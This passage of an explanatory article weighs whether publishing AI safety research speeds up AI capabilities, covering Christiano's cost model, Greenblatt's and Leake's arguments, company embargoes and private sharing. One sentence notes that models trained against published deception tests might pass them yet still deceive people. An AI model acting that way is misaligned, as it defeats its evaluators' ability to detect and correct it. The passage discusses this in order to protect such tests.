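Multiplying the three factors gives the harm as 1% to 10% of the benefit. Christiano thought the true figure was nearer 1%. Setting C at 10 assumes that safety research is only a tenth of the world's effort to reduce the risk, but the calculation assumes that capabilities research is the only thing bringing powerful AI closer. Christiano attributed less than 30% of that progress to capabilities research and the rest to such things as better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce.

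Many other safety researchers believed B was much higher, and Christiano considered this the most important disagreement. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit when C is 10.

| Safety researchers (A) | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 10 would mean that safety researchers advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as they could on purpose. Christiano reported that people often seemed to believe this about good alignment work in particular.

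The model has no dates, but the acceleration window affects B. A method adds nothing to B if nobody adopts it or if developers would have had it by then anyway.

C can also be applied to a single paper. In the example with a 1.1× gain, the temporary lead brought capabilities forward by three days in expectation. If C is 10, the paper would have to bring all safety research forward by a month to offset that harm, and few papers do. If only the lasting speed-up of just under a day matters, about nine days would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on whether dangerous systems could arrive during the window. Christiano also expected C to rise as the rest of the world did more to prepare, so 10 may now be too low.

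Ryan Greenblatt used a simpler comparison to argue that publishing less would rarely make sense. More than ten times as many people were working on AI capabilities as on AI safety. Assuming the two groups were equally able, capabilities progress would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities. If they instead stopped publishing and this slowed their work by half, safety research would lose 50%.

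The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a month of capabilities progress may matter more than a month of safety research. Over a year, a 10% speed-up brings capabilities forward by 1.2 months. If a month of capabilities progress matters ten times as much as a month of safety research (C = 10), that speed-up does as much harm as losing 12 months of safety research, which is more than the six months lost to secrecy. Greenblatt's upper limit therefore does not settle whether publishing does less harm than secrecy.

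More realistic inputs support Greenblatt. Christiano guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and computing power is limited. If a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, the speed-up would be below 1%. That is at most 0.12 months a year, equivalent to 1.2 months of safety research, whereas a 50% slowdown from secrecy would lose six months. But the 50% figure was only a supposition. If secrecy slowed safety research by 10% instead, the loss would also be about 1.2 months.

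A commenter objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, citing RLHF, which helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a widely useful product. Greenblatt was sceptical of the example and doubted that safety researchers' results improved products more than research aimed at products did, but agreed that they could speed up AI substantially if so. Greenblatt thought people concerned about safety had probably sped up AI more by working on capabilities directly. An average of 1% could still include one result with a very large effect among many with none, so a researcher who suspects they have such a result shouldn't rely on the average.

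### The case for withholding research

The safety researcher Tamsin Leake argued for much more secrecy. Leake thought that research almost never helps only safety, because understanding how AI works also helps people build it, and far more people with far more money are trying to build it. In Leake's view, researchers must solve the safety problem before someone builds a superintelligence, so a paper that helps safety can still do harm if it helps capabilities more.

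Leake also argued that safety work has more steps that must be done in sequence, so adding people can't make up for lost time. Nate Soares had made a similar argument, which Christiano rejected for lack of evidence. Leake recommended sharing ideas about AI only in private with trusted safety researchers. But no system for this existed, so Leake advised keeping the ideas to oneself.

In the discussion that followed, Leake described the more modest aim of making people weigh the effects of publishing instead of publishing by default. Leake also thought research on some subjects was usually safe to publish, such as what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to make it pursue them.

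Leo Gao, another safety researcher, replied that it is very hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities much. Companies already have more ideas than they can test, so they ignore most of those without strong evidence. In the simple model, p is very low for an untested idea and higher for a paper with good experiments. Another researcher added that safety work probably needs outside criticism more than capabilities work does. An engineer can check whether a change lowers a model's error, but there is no such test for a theory about how future systems might deceive people.

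Gao's argument relies on testing being expensive. AI agents that can run small experiments from published papers may let companies try many more ideas, which would raise p and shorten the lag. They could also help companies find methods on their own, which would shorten the rediscovery time. Whether publication becomes more or less costly depends on which effect is larger.

Leake and the Conjecture writers both pointed out that small harms add up, and three days per paper would add up quickly in a field that publishes hundreds of papers a year. But the inputs behind that figure can't be right for an average paper. If 100 safety papers a year each had a one-in-ten chance of producing a 1.1× gain, developers would adopt ten of these methods, for a combined gain of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6×. That is nearly as much as some estimates of the yearly improvement in methods from all AI research.

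Working from the whole field gives a more consistent figure. With A and B both at 10%, safety research supplies about 1% of progress. If publication makes each of its contributions arrive six months early, all published safety research together puts the frontier ahead by 1% of six months, or about two days. Doubling the rediscovery time to a year would raise the lead to only about four days. Keeping it at six months but setting B to 100% would raise the lead to nearly three weeks.

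Publishing a finding that others would have rediscovered can still do harm, because they get it sooner. Some of Christiano's critics argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference, good or bad, if other people would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. Publication also brings benefits forward. If a safety finding would take other safety researchers three years to rediscover but a frontier developer only six months, publication brings the benefit forward by much more than the harm.

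### Delays and company embargoes

A researcher who is unsure about a result can publish it later. Each month of delay shortens the acceleration window by a month until it reaches zero. The table shows this for three hypothetical methods, each with an adoption lag of eight months. The last three columns give the window in months.

| Rediscovery time (D) | Time to use own discovery (M) | Published at once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
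|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 18 | 8 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

A six-month delay is useless for the first method, removes the whole window for the second, and removes only a third of the 18-month window for the last. The 18-month figure is the upper end of Cottier's range for GPT-3. The methods that are hardest to rediscover need the longest delays, but a researcher can't easily tell in advance which methods those are.

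The harm from delaying publication is more certain. If a finding is useful for two years before models change too much for it to apply, a six-month delay loses a quarter of its useful life. During the delay, other developers go on training models without the fix, and other researchers may repeat the work. Errors in the finding also go unnoticed for longer because fewer people have checked it.

Companies delay and withhold research too, but mainly for commercial reasons. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* (2023) reported that Google had changed its policy on releasing AI studies, partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that by February 2024, Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked and OpenAI was releasing very little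 about its most advanced work. Anthropic said it was still committed to publishing its safety research.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Nolan recounts that it had become harder to publish work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind responded that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the research community.

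An embargo like this slows the frontier much less than a delay by an outside researcher, because DeepMind is itself a frontier developer. The embargo may keep the method from OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepMind can use it throughout the six months. If the embargo covers a paper on a product's weaknesses, safety researchers elsewhere lose six months, and the delay may not slow capabilities progress at all.

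Strict rules may also drive researchers away. Tom Hurd, founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind lost staff at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind was falling behind for several other reasons at the time, so the effect of the rules is unclear. If researchers leave because they can't publish, they may bring a rival some of the know-how that the embargo was supposed to protect.

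Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. An evaluation may accidentally reveal a method, but it usually describes what a model can do and how it fails. Christiano's "wild guess" in 2023 was that the benefits of sharing this kind of information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any speed-up. Greater awareness of what AI can do would attract investment, but it would also help governments and AI companies take precautions in time. His estimate doesn't cover papers that explain how to train a better model.

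### Sharing with selected groups

A researcher can share a result with a limited audience instead of waiting. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe a range of options in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). The most limited is a private document for a few people who are likely to benefit and whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential. A post on a forum such as LessWrong reaches a wider audience, many of whom care about safety. A preprint reaches academics in general, and a paper at a major conference reaches the most varied audience. However, a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than most papers.

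Hobbhahn and Chan would be most careful with basic insights into how neural networks function, because these could lead to new architectures or training methods. Techniques for detecting what a model represents internally carry less risk, and further examples of known findings carry very little. But they also expect the results most useful for safety to be the most useful for capabilities, so a rule based only on risk would tend to restrict the most valuable safety research.

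Some believe that most of a project's direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small group of researchers who work on similar problems. If so, circulating the work privately could preserve much of that benefit. But the rest of the field would lose access, which would most hurt newcomers and people without the right contacts. Researchers also need publications to get jobs and funding, and public work draws other scientists into the field.

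In the simple model, private circulation lowers the chance that the method reaches a frontier developer early. When rediscovery takes six months and M and L are both 8, open publication gives a window of six months. If the researcher instead shares the result privately and it leaks after two months, a frontier system first uses it in month 10 rather than month 14, a window of four months. With a one-in-four chance of such a leak, the average window is one month.

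This works only if nobody in the private group helps a frontier developer use the method. Many safety researchers work at frontier companies, and their colleagues may want to use what they learn. Adoption by one company is enough to open the window, so sharing with the safety team at one frontier company could advance capabilities as much as publishing openly. But leaving those teams out would exclude the people best placed to apply a safety method to the strongest models. To prevent such adoption, Soares's proposed network would rely on its members' promises. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought safety groups should set up such agreements before they had a dangerous finding to share.

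Some reasons for limiting circulation would apply even if the acceleration window were zero. If researchers publish all their tests for deception, developers might train models to pass those tests, and the models could still deceive people in other ways. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

Someone also has to judge each result, and new researchers are badly placed to do so. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) adapts Christiano's three factors to a single publication. Its A compares the number of people who would use the result for safety with the number who would use it for capabilities. A higher value now favors publication, whereas in the original it increased the harm, so multiplying the three factors no longer gives the ratio of harm to benefit. The author conceded that reliable numbers were almost impossible to find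 and advised researchers to ask someone more experienced.

Neel Nanda objected that people new to the field already worry far too much about publishing, and that their first projects are very unlikely to do serious harm. He also argued that having to ask a senior researcher's permission would put many of them off. The author later agreed, adding in a note that they had been too new to judge the risk and that their determination never to advance capabilities had held back their own work. Hobbhahn and Chan also tell beginners not to worry much about a first project.
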